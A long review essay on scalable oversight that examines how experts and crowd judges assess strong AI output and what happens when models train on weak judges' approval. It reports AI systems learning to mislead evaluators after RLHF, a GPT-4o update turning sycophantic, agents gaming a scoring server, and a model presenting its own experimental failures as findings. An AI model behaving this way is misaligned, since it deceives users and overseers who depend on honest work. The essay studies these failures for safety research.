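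People who had seen the crash favoured the cautious clips more than those who had seen good driving (p = 0.015). The effect was small (Cliff's delta = 0.31). If we picked one person at random from each group, the one who had seen the crash would be more cautious about 65% of the time, ignoring ties. Neither group differed significantly from the people who saw no video.

A short video can therefore change which clips people prefer. But nobody trained a car on these preferences, so the study does not show that correcting people's beliefs would produce a better driver. Dandekar and colleagues recommend telling judges about a learner's known limitations and showing them its current behaviour between rounds of feedback. Neither suggestion has much direct evidence yet, but the second seems sensible for a learner that is improving quickly. The trainers of Ho's virtual dog tracked its ability closely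 because they watched it every "day", whereas someone who sees only isolated pairs of clips has much less information about the learner's ability.

### Close answers and missed differences

A comparison can be hard because the two answers are almost equally good. This can happen at any level of skill, whether the judge is comparing two robots that keep falling over or two excellent essays, and a wrong choice then does little harm. But a wrong choice may do a great deal of harm when the comparison is hard because the judge cannot see why one answer is much better.

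Most labels do not distinguish between answers of nearly equal quality and a judge who cannot tell which is better. Meta's lowest category combined "negligibly better", which describes the answers, with "unsure", which describes the judge. Metcalf and colleagues offered "equal" and "cannot tell" as separate options, but a judge who misses a difference will still answer "equal".

Judges sometimes have clear preferences even when two models are close. *Similar Models, Broken Odds* (2026) analyses 1.8 million Chatbot Arena votes and finds that votes between versions of the same model are 1.37 times as decisive as the Bradley-Terry model predicts. The proposed explanation is that people compare near-copies on the few details that differ, and the effect is stronger when the answers are more similar in wording and formatting. Decisive votes help developers learn whether people prefer a new version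 to the old one, but the detail that settles a vote may have little to do with which answer is correct.

Researchers need ground truth to separate the two causes, and the walkers' scoring rule could supply it. They could compare early and late pairs with the same difference in score and check whether people pick the better clip less often in the late ones. If so, people would be getting worse at seeing differences of a given size. Metcalf and colleagues report how often people matched the perfect judge in each round, but not for pairs with equal score differences, so the late drop in matches for walking could mean only that the clips had become more alike.

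There is rarely a rule for scoring a language model's answers, but specialists can judge the same pairs as ordinary judges. If the specialists consistently choose one answer and can point to the error in the other, while ordinary judges are evenly split, the ordinary judges have missed a real difference. If the specialists are split too, the answers are probably close in quality, although everyone may have missed the same flaw. The early chatbot studies did not track how the two groups compared over time. The growing uncertainty at Meta and the falling accuracy at Anthropic could therefore have appeared because the answers became closer in quality, even if the judges were just as perceptive throughout.

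Bai and colleagues do describe one clear case of a missed difference, in which the people they hired often preferred answers containing web links that did not work. Anyone could have found this out by trying the links, but the researchers had not expected them to do much fact-checking. Judges who don't check information can miss errors even when the learner does not outperform them.

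## Expert judges of strong AI systems

Specialists who have time to check an answer should catch more errors than the hired judges who preferred answers with broken links. But even experts may reach a point where they can no longer improve a model's answers, and later a point where they can no longer tell which answers are wrong. Doctors have already reached the first point on some medical questions. It is harder to say how far experts are from the second, because most studies measure how often experts agree with each other rather than how often they are right.

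### Doctors who could not improve the answers

OpenAI released HealthBench in May 2025 to test how well AI systems answer in realistic conversations about health. *A Rubric-Based Controlled Comparison of Frontier Language Models on Expert-Authored Clinical Reasoning* (Ismail, Chen and Merali, 2026) reports that OpenAI built the test with 262 physicians, who wrote 48,562 different criteria for good answers across 5,000 conversations. An AI model checks each answer against the criteria for that conversation.

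OpenAI also had physicians write answers. Those who worked without AI scored well below the models. Others tried to improve answers the models had written, and they succeeded with those from September 2024 models but not with those from April 2025 models.

The newer answers could still be improved. The strongest model in OpenAI's test scored 0.60 out of 1, so its answers lacked much of what doctors had asked for. Individual doctors who read such answers did not add what was missing, even though other doctors had thought of it when they wrote the criteria.

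This limits what we can conclude from the experiment about experts as judges. Physicians as a group wrote a test on which the models lost many points, so they still knew things about good answers that the models did not act on. But one physician could no longer raise the score without seeing the list. The list may also undervalue what doctors add. Ismail and colleagues think that tests of this kind tend to reward completeness more than they penalise the omission of a single decisive point, and a busy doctor's short answer will do badly on completeness.

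In *Editing with AI* (2025), doctors changed only 34 of the 144 model-written drafts they were asked to edit, and they cut material more often than they added it. A typical edit shortened an answer from about 356 characters to 264. Cuts like these would tend to lower an answer's score on a checklist, though a worried patient may be better off with the shorter answer. The drafts seem to have helped, since raters marked 14 of the answers that doctors wrote from scratch as harmful, but only 7 of those that began as model drafts. Still, one doctor complained that the model's answers "can manipulate our thinking", and *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) reports a similar trade-off.

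### Professionals comparing finished work

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), a study from OpenAI, extended the comparison to 44 occupations. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience turned their own work into tasks, such as preparing the profit and loss accounts of a concert tour. For 220 of these tasks, other members of the same occupation compared a model's work with a human professional's, without being told which was which. The blinding was imperfect because OpenAI's models used a lot of dashes and the name of xAI's model, Grok, occasionally appeared in its output.

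The graders preferred GPT-4o's work to the professional's 12.5% of the time and GPT-5's work 39% of the time. Claude Opus 4.1 did best of the models tested, and graders judged 47.6% of its work as good as the professional's or better.

Two graders who looked at the same work agreed 70.8% of the time, with half credit when one of them called a tie. They agreed more about weak models than about strong ones. Some of that decline would occur simply because votes split more evenly when models are stronger, so it doesn't by itself show that experts judge less reliably as models improve. Suppose, ignoring ties, that two graders voted at random, each favouring the model 12.5% of the time. They would still agree on 78% of cases (0.125² + 0.875²), because both would usually vote for the human. If each favoured the model 39% of the time, they would agree on only 52%. Patwardhan and colleagues also note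 that weak models' work is easier to tell from a professional's.

The graders could disagree without anyone having made a mistake, because they considered style and layout as well as correctness. Two competent accountants can reasonably want different things from a spreadsheet.

Patwardhan and colleagues later showed other experts work by GPT-5 that had lost to the human professional's. In about 23% of their ratings, these experts judged the model's work better than the human's. In about 29%, they judged it unfit for use, including about 3% in which they called it catastrophic, meaning harmful or dangerously wrong. Most often, they judged it acceptable but weaker than the human's.

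So a second expert quite often overturned a rejection. The false positive rate would be more useful here, but Patwardhan and colleagues had only the model's losses reviewed a second time. If a grader missed a wrong number in a polished report and picked the model as the winner, the second review would not have caught the mistake.

There is some reason to worry that expert judges are swayed by how a report looks. Claude Opus 4.1 stood out for formatting and slide layout and GPT-5 for accuracy, and Claude ranked first. Prompting GPT-5 to inspect its files for visual defects raised its win rate by 5 percentage points. More than half of its PDFs had contained stray black squares. A client would mind such defects, but they are much easier to see than a wrong assumption in a financial model.

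Looking for the wrong assumption takes time. Graders spent an average of 109 minutes on a task the first time they reviewed it, compared with the 404 minutes that a professional needed to do it. Patwardhan and colleagues estimate the time required when an expert tries a model once, reviews the result and redoes the work if it falls short:

expected time = M + R + (1 − w)H

If a professional reviews the model's work and redoes it when it isn't good enough, the expected time is M + R + (1 − w)H, where M is the model's working time, R the review time, H the time a professional needs to do the task, and w the chance that the model's work is good enough. With GPT-5's win rate of 39%, and ignoring the few minutes the model takes, this comes to 109 + 0.61 × 404, or about 355 minutes. If w rose to 85%, the total would fall to about 170 minutes, including 109 for review. As the model gets better,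 review takes up a larger share of the remaining time and becomes more tempting to skip. The formula also assumes that the reviewer can tell whether the work is good enough.

Newer models have reached roughly that level. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.5* lists wins or ties of 84.9% for GPT-5.5 and 80.3% for Claude Opus 4.7. EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Astra Scores 62.7% and 99.9%…* (2026) notes that OpenAI gave no GDPval result for its later model GPT-6 Astra. Comparing a model with a human professional becomes less informative when the model nearly always wins or ties. Patwardhan and colleagues had suggested replacing the human's work with a stronger model's when this happens. Experts would then be choosing between two pieces of work that may both be better than their own.

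Later studies have also replaced the human graders with models. *Joules-to-GDP* (2026) used one of Google's smaller models to grade GDPval tasks, and the model agreed with human experts on 23 of 32 comparisons, or 72%. That is close to the rate at which GDPval's human graders agreed with each other, but the two studies counted ties differently, and with only 32 comparisons the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 55% to 84%. Even equal rates would show only that the model predicts experts' verdicts as well as another expert does.

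### Physicians and AI judges on five clinical tasks

In *Scaling Clinical Judgment to Evaluate Medical AI*, Buckley, Kanjee and colleagues (2026) assembled 9,217 scores that 11 physicians had given to answers written by clinicians and AI models. They compared the physicians with three leading AI models acting as judges and with PrecepTron, a smaller model they trained on physicians' scores for 2 to 46 cases per task.

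| Task | Agreement between physicians | Physicians' kappa | Best leading AI model's agreement with physicians | PrecepTron's agreement with physicians |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosing published hospital cases | 92% | 0.68 | 87% (GPT-5) | 92% |
| Explaining a diagnosis, scored out of 19 | 67% | 0.92 | 68% (Gemini 3.1 Pro) | 61% |
| Deciding on treatment and further care | 95% | 0.90 | 84% (Claude Opus 4.6) | 80% |
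| Writing consultation notes | 77% | 0.83 | 82% (Claude Opus 4.6) | 81% |
| Diagnosing emergency patients | 88% | 0.66 | 91% (Claude Opus 4.6) | 91% |

In these percentages, two scores count as agreeing if they differ by at most one point on the 0-to-5 scale used for the two diagnosis tasks, or by at most 10% of the scale on the other tasks. The kappa corrects for chance agreement and gives more weight to large disagreements, and it ranks the tasks quite differently. Physicians agreed least often when they scored explanations out of 19, yet that task has the highest kappa because their disagreements were small compared with the differences between answers. On emergency diagnosis, they agreed 88% of the time, but the kappa was the lowest of the five. Agreement can be high despite a low kappa when most answers deserve high marks, because two graders who give high marks by default will often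 agree.

Buckley and colleagues normally repeated the rarer scores in PrecepTron's training data so that it saw enough bad answers. When they skipped this step for consultation notes, its percentage agreement with physicians hardly changed, but its kappa fell from 0.72 to 0.51 because it had drifted towards giving the most common scores. They therefore advise including answers from weak models when training such a judge, since a strong model's answers alone would teach it little about recognising poor ones. Human experts who review only a strong model's work may face the same difficulty, though the study did not test this.

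The leading AI models also disagreed with one another and with the physicians. On the explanations scored out of 19, GPT-5 matched the physicians only 30% of the time and Claude 28%, mostly because the models were stricter, with average marks of 59% and 57% compared with the physicians' 74%. We can't tell from these scores whether the models were too harsh or the physicians too generous, because the physicians' verdicts serve as the answer key. Buckley and colleagues state that a judge trained on a panel's scores inherits the panel's biases and does not re-examine the underlying medicine.

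One of Buckley and colleagues' own examples suggests that PrecepTron grades generously. GPT-5 saw only the beginning of a case, in which a 70-year-old woman had a racing heart and fatigue. It suggested three diagnoses, an overactive thyroid and two heart rhythm disturbances. The woman actually had a hole between her oesophagus and the sac around her heart, a complication of an earlier heart procedure. PrecepTron still gave the answer full marks, which the researchers think may reflect lenient grading by the physicians it learned from.

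The scoring schemes may also be lenient. On four of five questions about treatment, GPT-5 earned at least 80% of the marks after reading at most 50 tokens (about 40 words) of the case, either because the question revealed the important details or because sensible general advice was enough. Physicians agreed with each other 95% of the time on treatment questions, perhaps partly because generic advice sounded right to them.

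### Cases that models fail

Specialists can still find many mistakes in AI systems' answers when they know what happened to the patient. Sharma, Sharma and Baalwan (2026), in *ClinEdge*, gave 32 real cases, nearly all with X-rays or other images, to seven AI systems, including ChatGPT 5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5. An orthopaedic surgeon graded the 224 answers against each patient's documented course, including what surgeons found when they operated, and a panel of 19 physicians reviewed every grade. Only 47 passed. The best systems each passed 8 of the 32 cases, and all seven failed the same 11.

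The AI systems often failed in the same way. All seven missed the second fracture in one hip X-ray. On 9 of the 11 multiple-choice cases, most systems picked the same wrong option. A doctor who asked a second system would often have got the same wrong answer. The wrong answers were also fluent and expressed no uncertainty, so a doctor could not have spotted them by their tone.

Sharma and colleagues chose these cases because experts expected the models to fail them, so the 21% pass rate is a poor guide to how the models would do with ordinary patients. It is also weaker evidence than it may seem that experts can spot the models' errors, because the graders knew the outcome. It is far easier to notice that an answer overlooks a second fracture if you know there was one. To test whether specialists would have caught the error unaided, researchers would have to show the X-ray and the answer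 to surgeons who had not seen the patient's records.

In a study by Ismail and colleagues, clinicians made the answer key by writing five difficult scenarios, drafting an ideal answer to each, and breaking the answers down into 184 criteria weighted by importance. GPT 5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro met every criterion for style and 80 to 90% of the trivial ones, but only 32 to 42% of the critical ones. All three models missed the same 55 of the 108 critical criteria.

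Ismail and colleagues kept only scenarios on which the three models averaged below 0.60, which guaranteed low scores. One scenario, about a woman with asthma, twins and dangerously high blood pressure, accounts for 33 of the 55 shared failures. Without it, the models jointly missed 22 of 70 critical criteria, or 31%. A central failure in that scenario was calling the drug labetalol unsuitable for someone with asthma, when the clinicians wanted the models to weigh its risks against its benefits. That criticism is fair, but it concerns clinical judgement, and there is no real patient whose outcome could show who was right.

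In the same study, the three models were given the clinicians' list and agreed with the experts 93 to 95% of the time about whether an answer met a criterion. The clinicians reconsidered a rating whenever two of the three models disputed it, which may have raised the figure. Even so, models that left out most of the critical points could usually recognise the omission once a clinician had written the point down. The models needed the specialists mainly to identify what to look for. The HealthBench physicians also provided this as a group, but not when they were editing alone.

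Experts sometimes rate AI systems above human professionals. *Performance of Clinical AI System and Physicians and Frontier Language Models* (Nkansah, Plotnitskaya and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with eight Polish physicians in 150 simulated consultations. Doctorina, a commercial system, named the intended diagnosis in 82% of cases, and the physicians did so in 57%. Physician reviewers rated Doctorina's treatment plans at 83.7 out of 100, against 61.2 for the physicians' plans. Most of the researchers work for the company behind Doctorina, which is a reason for caution, but the reviewers rated plans from Claude Opus 5, a general-purpose model, slightly higher than Doctorina's.

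The reviewers' ratings had little to do with whether the diagnosis was right. Doctorina gave a different diagnosis from the intended one in 27 cases, and in 14 of these the reviewers still rated both its proposed tests and its treatment as good or excellent. These ratings may be justified, since the first tests for two similar illnesses are often the same. But reviewers would also give such ratings if they were approving plausible plans for the wrong illness, and because the patients were simulated, there were no outcomes to show whether the plans worked.

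### Staff grading the work they know best

Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, has tested models on its own staff's work. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) graded models by the standards they apply to employees, on tasks such as designing graphics and planning research. According to *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026), the October test covered six models and 11 tasks. The top models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements, and Hong and colleagues would have rejected or sent back the work on every task.

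In one of the mistakes the expert judges caught, GPT-6 Astra ran a small experiment on other models with a token limit so low that 22% of the runs could not return an answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. This kind of mistake should worry anyone who relies on AI research, because a reader of the write-up might well have believed it. Someone who had run such experiments would want to know why so many answers were blank.

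*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports a second round from November, in which again none of six models met the employee standard on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Claude Fable 5.2, although the two are nearly tied on Epoch's index of benchmark results. The expert graders therefore detected a difference that the benchmarks did not show. The models were worse at grading than the experts, and preferred their own output to better human work.

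Epoch's staff have an advantage as judges because they do these jobs and can reconstruct how the work should have gone. But they also define the standard, so some of the lost points reflect house style, as when a designer found one of Fable's charts cluttered. They can also find fault with a shrinking range of tasks. Hong and colleagues dropped a basic charting task from the October test because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first attempt.

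### More work than reviewers can read

All these experts had time to examine what they were judging, which experts outside a study don't always have. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI posted 722 mathematics manuscripts written by an unreleased model, with solutions to, or progress on, 372 problems. The next day it withdrew three of them because of a sign error (Retraction Watch, 2026, *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts…*).

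After one day, people had found fatal errors in three of the 722 papers, or 0.4%. That is not an estimate of the share that contain one, because nobody can read 722 research papers in a day. The Xena post reports that about 45% of them came with Lean code, which leaves roughly 400 without a proof that a computer can check. Even at an optimistic pace of one paper every working day, a specialist would need more than a year and a half to check those.

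Checking such results is more important because they are selected from a large number of attempts. Mowshowitz (2026), in *New Math from OpenAI*, writes that the model had worked on about 4,000 problems, mostly from a single prompt. Suppose that about 3,600 of those attempts failed and that whatever screening took place let through 1% of the failures. Then 36 of the 372 results would be false, or about one in ten. The 1% is invented, but it shows that even a screening step that is nearly always right can leave many errors for human readers to find.

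Software companies face the same problem. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He et al., 2026) followed 802 developers at a firm that had ordered them to double their output with AI. Pull requests (proposed code changes) per developer did double, and the share that the firm later reverted did not rise.

This is somewhat reassuring, because if reviewers had started approving changes that immediately broke the product, a larger share of changes should have been reverted. (The total number of reversions would still double if their share stayed the same, and someone has to deal with each one.) But a team reverts a change only after noticing a problem and deciding that undoing the change is the best remedy. Often it is easier to leave the change in place and add a repair, which does not count as a reversion. A security hole may go unnoticed until somebody exploits it. Duplicated or needlessly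 complicated code may never cause a visible failure but will slow later work.

Using reversions to judge reviewers is also circular, because the people who decide what to revert are often the same people who had too little time to review it. If they understand less of the code than they used to, they will find fewer of its faults, and the reversion rate could hold steady or even fall while quality declined. A fairer test would be to have engineers with plenty of time search for defects in random samples of changes accepted before and after the order to double output.

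### When an expert's verdict can be trusted

Experts' judgments are most reliable when something other than their own opinion can correct them. Surgeons can compare an AI system's reading of an X-ray with what they found in the operating theatre, and mathematicians can run a proof through Lean. Epoch's researchers can re-examine the blank answers and rerun the experiment with a larger token allowance. In these cases, if the expert has time to check the work, it hardly matters whether the model is better at producing it.

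Business reports, treatment plans and consultation notes usually have no outcome to check expert judgments against, so researchers measure how often the experts agree. A panel that agrees 95% of the time could still share a blind spot, though the experts may well be right most of the time. Researchers could test GDPval's graders more directly by planting a serious error in an attractive report and counting how many graders still prefer it. The test would be worth repeating with subtler errors and newer models.

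An unformalised proof that no specialist has read, or a code change that a hurried colleague approved, may have no independent check, in which case the absence of complaints is weak evidence of quality. Reviewers in these cases mostly lack time, so having more of them would help, except with work that specialists cannot follow however long they spend on it. None of these studies measures how much of that work already exists.

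## Models trained on the approval of weaker judges

When a grader overlooks an error in a report, the damage is usually limited to that report, but if the verdict becomes training data, the learner may repeat that kind of error because it earned approval. Researchers have tested how often this happens by training models on the verdicts of weaker judges and comparing the models' answers with ground truth. Some learners gained approval without becoming more accurate, while others became more accurate than the judges who trained them.

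### More approval without more right answers

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) ran the main controlled test with human judges in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They used two tasks with known answers. In the reading task, a model chooses one of two answers to a question about a passage of roughly 5,000 tokens (about 4,000 words) and argues for its choice. In the programming task, it writes a program, which counts as correct only if it passes every test for that problem (34 on average).

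The researchers trained small, 7-billion-parameter models by reinforcement learning. For the reading task, they tried two reward models, one trained on people's verdicts on arguments of this kind and a general one trained on votes from Chatbot Arena. They had too few human verdicts to train a reward model for the programming task. People in a pilot study had mostly checked programs by running two or three simple tests, so the researchers rewarded any program that passed the two simplest tests in the set.

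People then judged the models' answers to 250 questions per task, without knowing whether an answer came from before or after training. For the reading task, 35 people hired online had three minutes per answer and could consult the passage. For the programming task, ten students who had used the language before had ten minutes per program and could run their own tests.

| Task and reward | Change in approval | Judges' error rate, before and after training | False positive rate, before and after training |
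|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward model | +6.0 points | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward model | +9.4 points | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Programming | +14.3 points | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

True accuracy barely improved in any of the three cases. *The Policy Cliff* (2025), which restates the result, reports that it fell by 1.8 points with the general reward model. The false positive rates cover only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so the rise does not come from the model failing different questions. Reduced effort by the judges does not explain it either, since they used their full three minutes on the reading answers both before and after training, and spent slightly longer on the programs written after training (558 seconds against 540). In one of the reading tests, the judges did worse than chance after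 training.

When Wen and colleagues rewarded actual correctness instead, accuracy rose and the model's remaining mistakes misled people far less often. This suggests that the flawed reward, rather than reinforcement learning itself, made the wrong answers more convincing. They also tested a detector that uses a model's internal activity. It had almost perfectly identified a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed code, but it did little better than chance on their own model.

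*Machine Bullshit* (2025) reports a related pattern. After RLHF, more than 80% of a model's answers received the top satisfaction rating, a 48% increase, while all four kinds of misleading language the study measured became more common. The study did not repeat the experiment by Wen and colleagues, and the one attempt to repeat that experiment produced a different result.

### A learner that could not see the story

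Fluri, Chandna and Carroll wanted to build on the reading experiment, but their copy of the trained model chose the same option, always A or always B, about 98% of the time. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (ICLR Blogposts), they trace the problem to the original code, which cut each story to about 482 tokens. They used GPT-4o to check the shortened stories and found that 86 to 88% no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The reward models received none of the story. The learner usually could not find the right answer and would have earned no more reward for finding it, so it could learn little except how to sound convincing.

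They reran the training with the general reward model, this time giving both the learner and the reward model the full story. They also used a newer base model and let it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% as the reward rose. When they truncated the story again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance and no longer fell as the reward rose. The missing text therefore explains why the learner did not improve, but the slight decline in the original experiment must have depended partly on something else, such as the older model.

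They did not repeat the human part of the study, so we don't know whether the false positive rate would have risen in the corrected version. A model that is right 72% of the time could still be more convincing than before on the 28% it gets wrong.

Wen's team replies in a second version of the critique, *Is the evidence in Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans*, on the forum LessWrong. They say that truncation is common in training software, and that they withheld the passage from the reward model on purpose because people with little time cannot check a long text either. This is a fair defence of the reward model, which was meant to stand in for a judge who can't check the answer, but a weaker defence of the truncated stories, because a learner trained on a fragment had hardly outgrown judges who had the whole passage.

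The reading result still shows that people approve more wrong answers after a model has trained on a reward that cannot distinguish right answers from wrong ones. It is weaker evidence of what happens when the learner can answer correctly. The programming result is better evidence of that, although it has a milder version of the same flaw, because the code cut off about a third of the problem descriptions. Fluri and colleagues did not retrain the programming model, but they write that they would be somewhat surprised if truncation explained most of the programming effect.

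### Students that outperform a weak teacher

In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns and colleagues at OpenAI replaced the human judge with a small model. They first trained the small model on correct answers and had it label new questions. They then trained a much larger model on those labels, mistakes included. Finally, they trained another copy of the larger model on correct answers, to find out how well it could have done. The *performance gap recovered*, or PGR, compares the three:

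PGR = (student's accuracy − teacher's accuracy) / (ceiling − teacher's accuracy)

The ceiling is the accuracy of the copy trained on correct answers. A student that does no better than its teacher scores 0, and one that reaches the ceiling scores 1.

*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) reports averages for 180 such training runs on 15 language tasks. The teachers were right 79.2% of the time, the students 82.5%, and the copies trained on correct answers 86.3%. The PGR calculated from these averages is (82.5 − 79.2) / (86.3 − 79.2), or about 0.46, so the students recovered nearly half of the gap even though their teachers were wrong on about a fifth of the questions.

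Burns and colleagues found a similar figure when a model about as capable as GPT-2 labelled language tasks for GPT-4, which typically recovered about half of the gap. On chess puzzles, the PGR could exceed 40% when the teacher was only somewhat smaller than the student, but it was close to zero with the smallest teachers. Students did worst on the task most like RLHF, predicting which of two chatbot answers people prefer, where they usually recovered only about 10% of the gap.

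The students copied some of their teachers' mistakes. Goel and colleagues looked at questions that the teacher got wrong but the larger model could answer after training on correct answers. The student was right on 71.9% of these, so it repeated the teacher's error on the other 28%. Burns and colleagues found that larger students repeated fewer of their teacher's errors than smaller ones, even though they had more capacity to memorise them. The researchers reduced copying further by rewarding the student for confidence in its own answers, even when those answers contradicted the label. For the largest gap between teacher and student on the language tasks, this raised the median PGR from about 25% to nearly 80%. None of their methods worked on every task.

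### Why a person's errors may be easier to learn

Burns and colleagues warn that models may avoid imitating their teacher's errors more easily in these experiments than they will when the teacher is a person. A large model learns from vast amounts of human writing, so it has probably learned a good deal about what people believe, including what they get wrong. If many web pages repeat a misconception, for example, the model can predict that a human judge will share it. The model has had much less reason to learn the mistakes specific to a small model.

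They also point out that the text the large model learned from contains correct human answers to questions like those in the tests, so the weak labels may only have had to draw out knowledge the model already had. No such text would exist for a problem that nobody has solved.

Later work has found better methods and firmer limits. *How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?* (2025) confirms that strong students overfit to wrong labels. Discarding suspect labels helps only partly, because the remaining questions tend to be less useful for learning to solve hard ones. Improving both the labels and the questions raised the PGR on mathematics problems, to as much as 100% for some models. *Trust Functions* (2026) uses a model's internal activity to decide which of the teacher's labels to trust. *Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization* (2025) shows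 that briefly training on biased weak labels does not in general lead to the right answer, however many labels there are. In that paper's test, GPT-3.5 Turbo learned no mathematical reasoning from weaker models.

A recent result shows how fragile such gains can be. In Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers*, two human researchers spent a week improving existing methods on a pair of small open models and reached a PGR of 0.23. A team of Claude agents then reached 0.97 after another five days. But the agents had access to a server that scored their attempts, and Anthropic reports in its technical write-up that they sometimes gamed the score in ways its researchers had not expected. According to The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task*, the improvement did not carry over to Anthropic's production model.

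### Mistakes that teacher and student have in common

A student can learn from a teacher's labels only where the two would have answered differently. Goel and colleagues found that students gained much more when their errors differed from the teacher's. The correlation between error similarity and improvement was −0.85, or −0.35 after accounting for the accuracy gap between student and teacher. They also compared 130 language models and found that the more capable ones made more similar mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports the same trend, with the most overlap among accurate models and among models from the same developer.

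Shared mistakes also distort a model's judgments of other models. In one of the comparisons by Goel and colleagues, a large Qwen model judged a smaller Qwen model to be right 71% of the time and a Llama model 67% of the time. On a multiple-choice version of the same questions, the smaller Qwen model scored 41% and the Llama model 51%. A learner trained on such a judge's approval would earn rewards for mistakes the judge also makes.

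Adding more judges helps less when they tend to make the same mistakes. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) finds that when several models get a legal question wrong, they pick the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model, even though at least one of the 15 was right on 98.4%.

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, explain why choosing judges from different model families makes little difference. If two judges accept a false claim with probabilities p₁ and p₂, and the correlation between their errors is ρ, the chance that both accept it is:

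p₁p₂ + ρ √(p₁(1 − p₁)) √(p₂(1 − p₂))

Suppose two judges each accept 20% of false claims. If their errors were independent, both would accept the same false claim 4% of the time. Using one of their methods, Gorbett and colleagues measured an error correlation of 0.36 within model families, which would raise that figure to 9.8%. The correlation across families was 0.26, which would lower it only to 8.2%. Halving each judge's error rate while keeping the correlation at 0.36 would lower it to 4.2%. In their data on 15 models, pairing across families reduced shared errors from 9.8% to 8.9% by one method and slightly increased them by another.

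Some errors that two models share can be detected without an answer key. If a model agrees that 61 is less than 72 and also that 61 is more than 72, one of those answers must be wrong. Gorbett and colleagues counted the cases in which two models both contradicted themselves this way, and could certify that at least 11% of the claims the models agreed on were false. This count missed most shared errors, because they involved no contradiction, and the true share was as high as 37%.

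### The rise and fall of the true score

Feedback from a judge who never errs can still produce a bad model, because the learner usually optimises a reward model that copies the judge's preferences imperfectly. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) isolated this effect in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* by replacing human judges with a large "gold" reward model, whose scores counted as the truth. They trained smaller reward models on its preferences, then optimised language models against the smaller models. As optimisation continued, the smaller reward model's score kept rising, while the gold score rose at first and then fell.

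They measured how far a model had moved from its starting point as d, the square root of the KL divergence. When the model wrote n answers and the reward model picked the best, the gold score followed

R = d(α − βd)

and when the model trained by reinforcement learning, it followed

R = d(α − β ln d)

where α and β depend on the reward model. In the first case, the gold score peaks at d = α/2β and returns to its starting value at twice that distance. In the second, it takes about 2.7 times the distance of the peak to lose the whole gain. Gao and colleagues fitted the first formula to data for up to 1,000 answers and then used it to predict the results for up to 60,000. The prediction held.

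Under ordinary assumptions, random error in the reward model would not produce this curve. If each score is the true quality plus independent, normally distributed noise that varies as much as quality does, every extra point of score brings half a point of quality on average, so average quality keeps rising with the score. Gao and colleagues conclude that either the noise breaks those assumptions, perhaps through extreme errors of the kind Kwa and colleagues analysed, or the reward model errs in some other way.

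Larger reward models and more comparisons led to better results. The KL penalty did not raise the gold score at any given distance from the start and only stopped training sooner, although Gao and colleagues caution that this may depend on their settings. They also compared learners with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters. The larger one gained less, but both peaked at almost the same distance, and the gap between their apparent and true scores was about the same. It is mildly reassuring that the more capable learner was no better at exploiting the reward model, but a fivefold difference in size is small and neither learner was larger than the gold judge.

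*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) finds that the same formula fits methods that train directly on comparisons, using GPT-4's verdicts as the measure of true quality. Correcting for answer length did not remove the decline. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) notes that Gao and colleagues never found an explicit law for how the curve changes with the number of comparisons. Developers would need such a law to calculate how many comparisons would let them train longer without passing the peak.

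### The GPT-4o update that users liked

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI finished releasing an update that made GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, noticeably more sycophantic. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later. Its *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers.

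Before release, the model did well on OpenAI's standard tests, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour "felt" slightly off, and some were concerned about its tone and style, but sycophancy was not on their list of things to check, and OpenAI had no specific test for it. The company released the update because of the users' positive response, and later called this the wrong decision.

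The evidence does not establish that the thumbs-up button caused the sycophancy, because the same update also changed how the model used its memory of past conversations and added fresher data. OpenAI's "early assessment" was that each change looked beneficial alone but that in combination they "may have played a part" in the problem. It believed that together they had weakened its main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. OpenAI describes no experiment that removed one change at a time and gives no measurement of sycophancy before and after the update. In an earlier statement, quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), it blamed too much focus on "short-term feedback".

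After two days of wider use, OpenAI could tell from user feedback and its own monitoring that something was wrong, so the episode does not show that users were unable to recognise sycophancy. People may enjoy a flattering answer when they receive it and object only once they notice the pattern. A button for rating one answer at a time would record their enjoyment but not their later objection. The case is good evidence that approval ratings can look good while behaviour gets worse. It is weak evidence about learners that exceed their users' ability to judge.

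### Tired overseers as teachers

Approval might also become less reliable because of how AI systems affect the people giving it. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) describes a possible feedback loop. Someone who supervises an AI agent, a system that carries out many steps by itself, has to approve a long series of plans and actions. As supervisors tire or lose practice, they approve more quickly. If developers treat those approvals as signs of success and train on them, the agent learns to produce confident, easily skimmed plans, which make careful checking even less likely.

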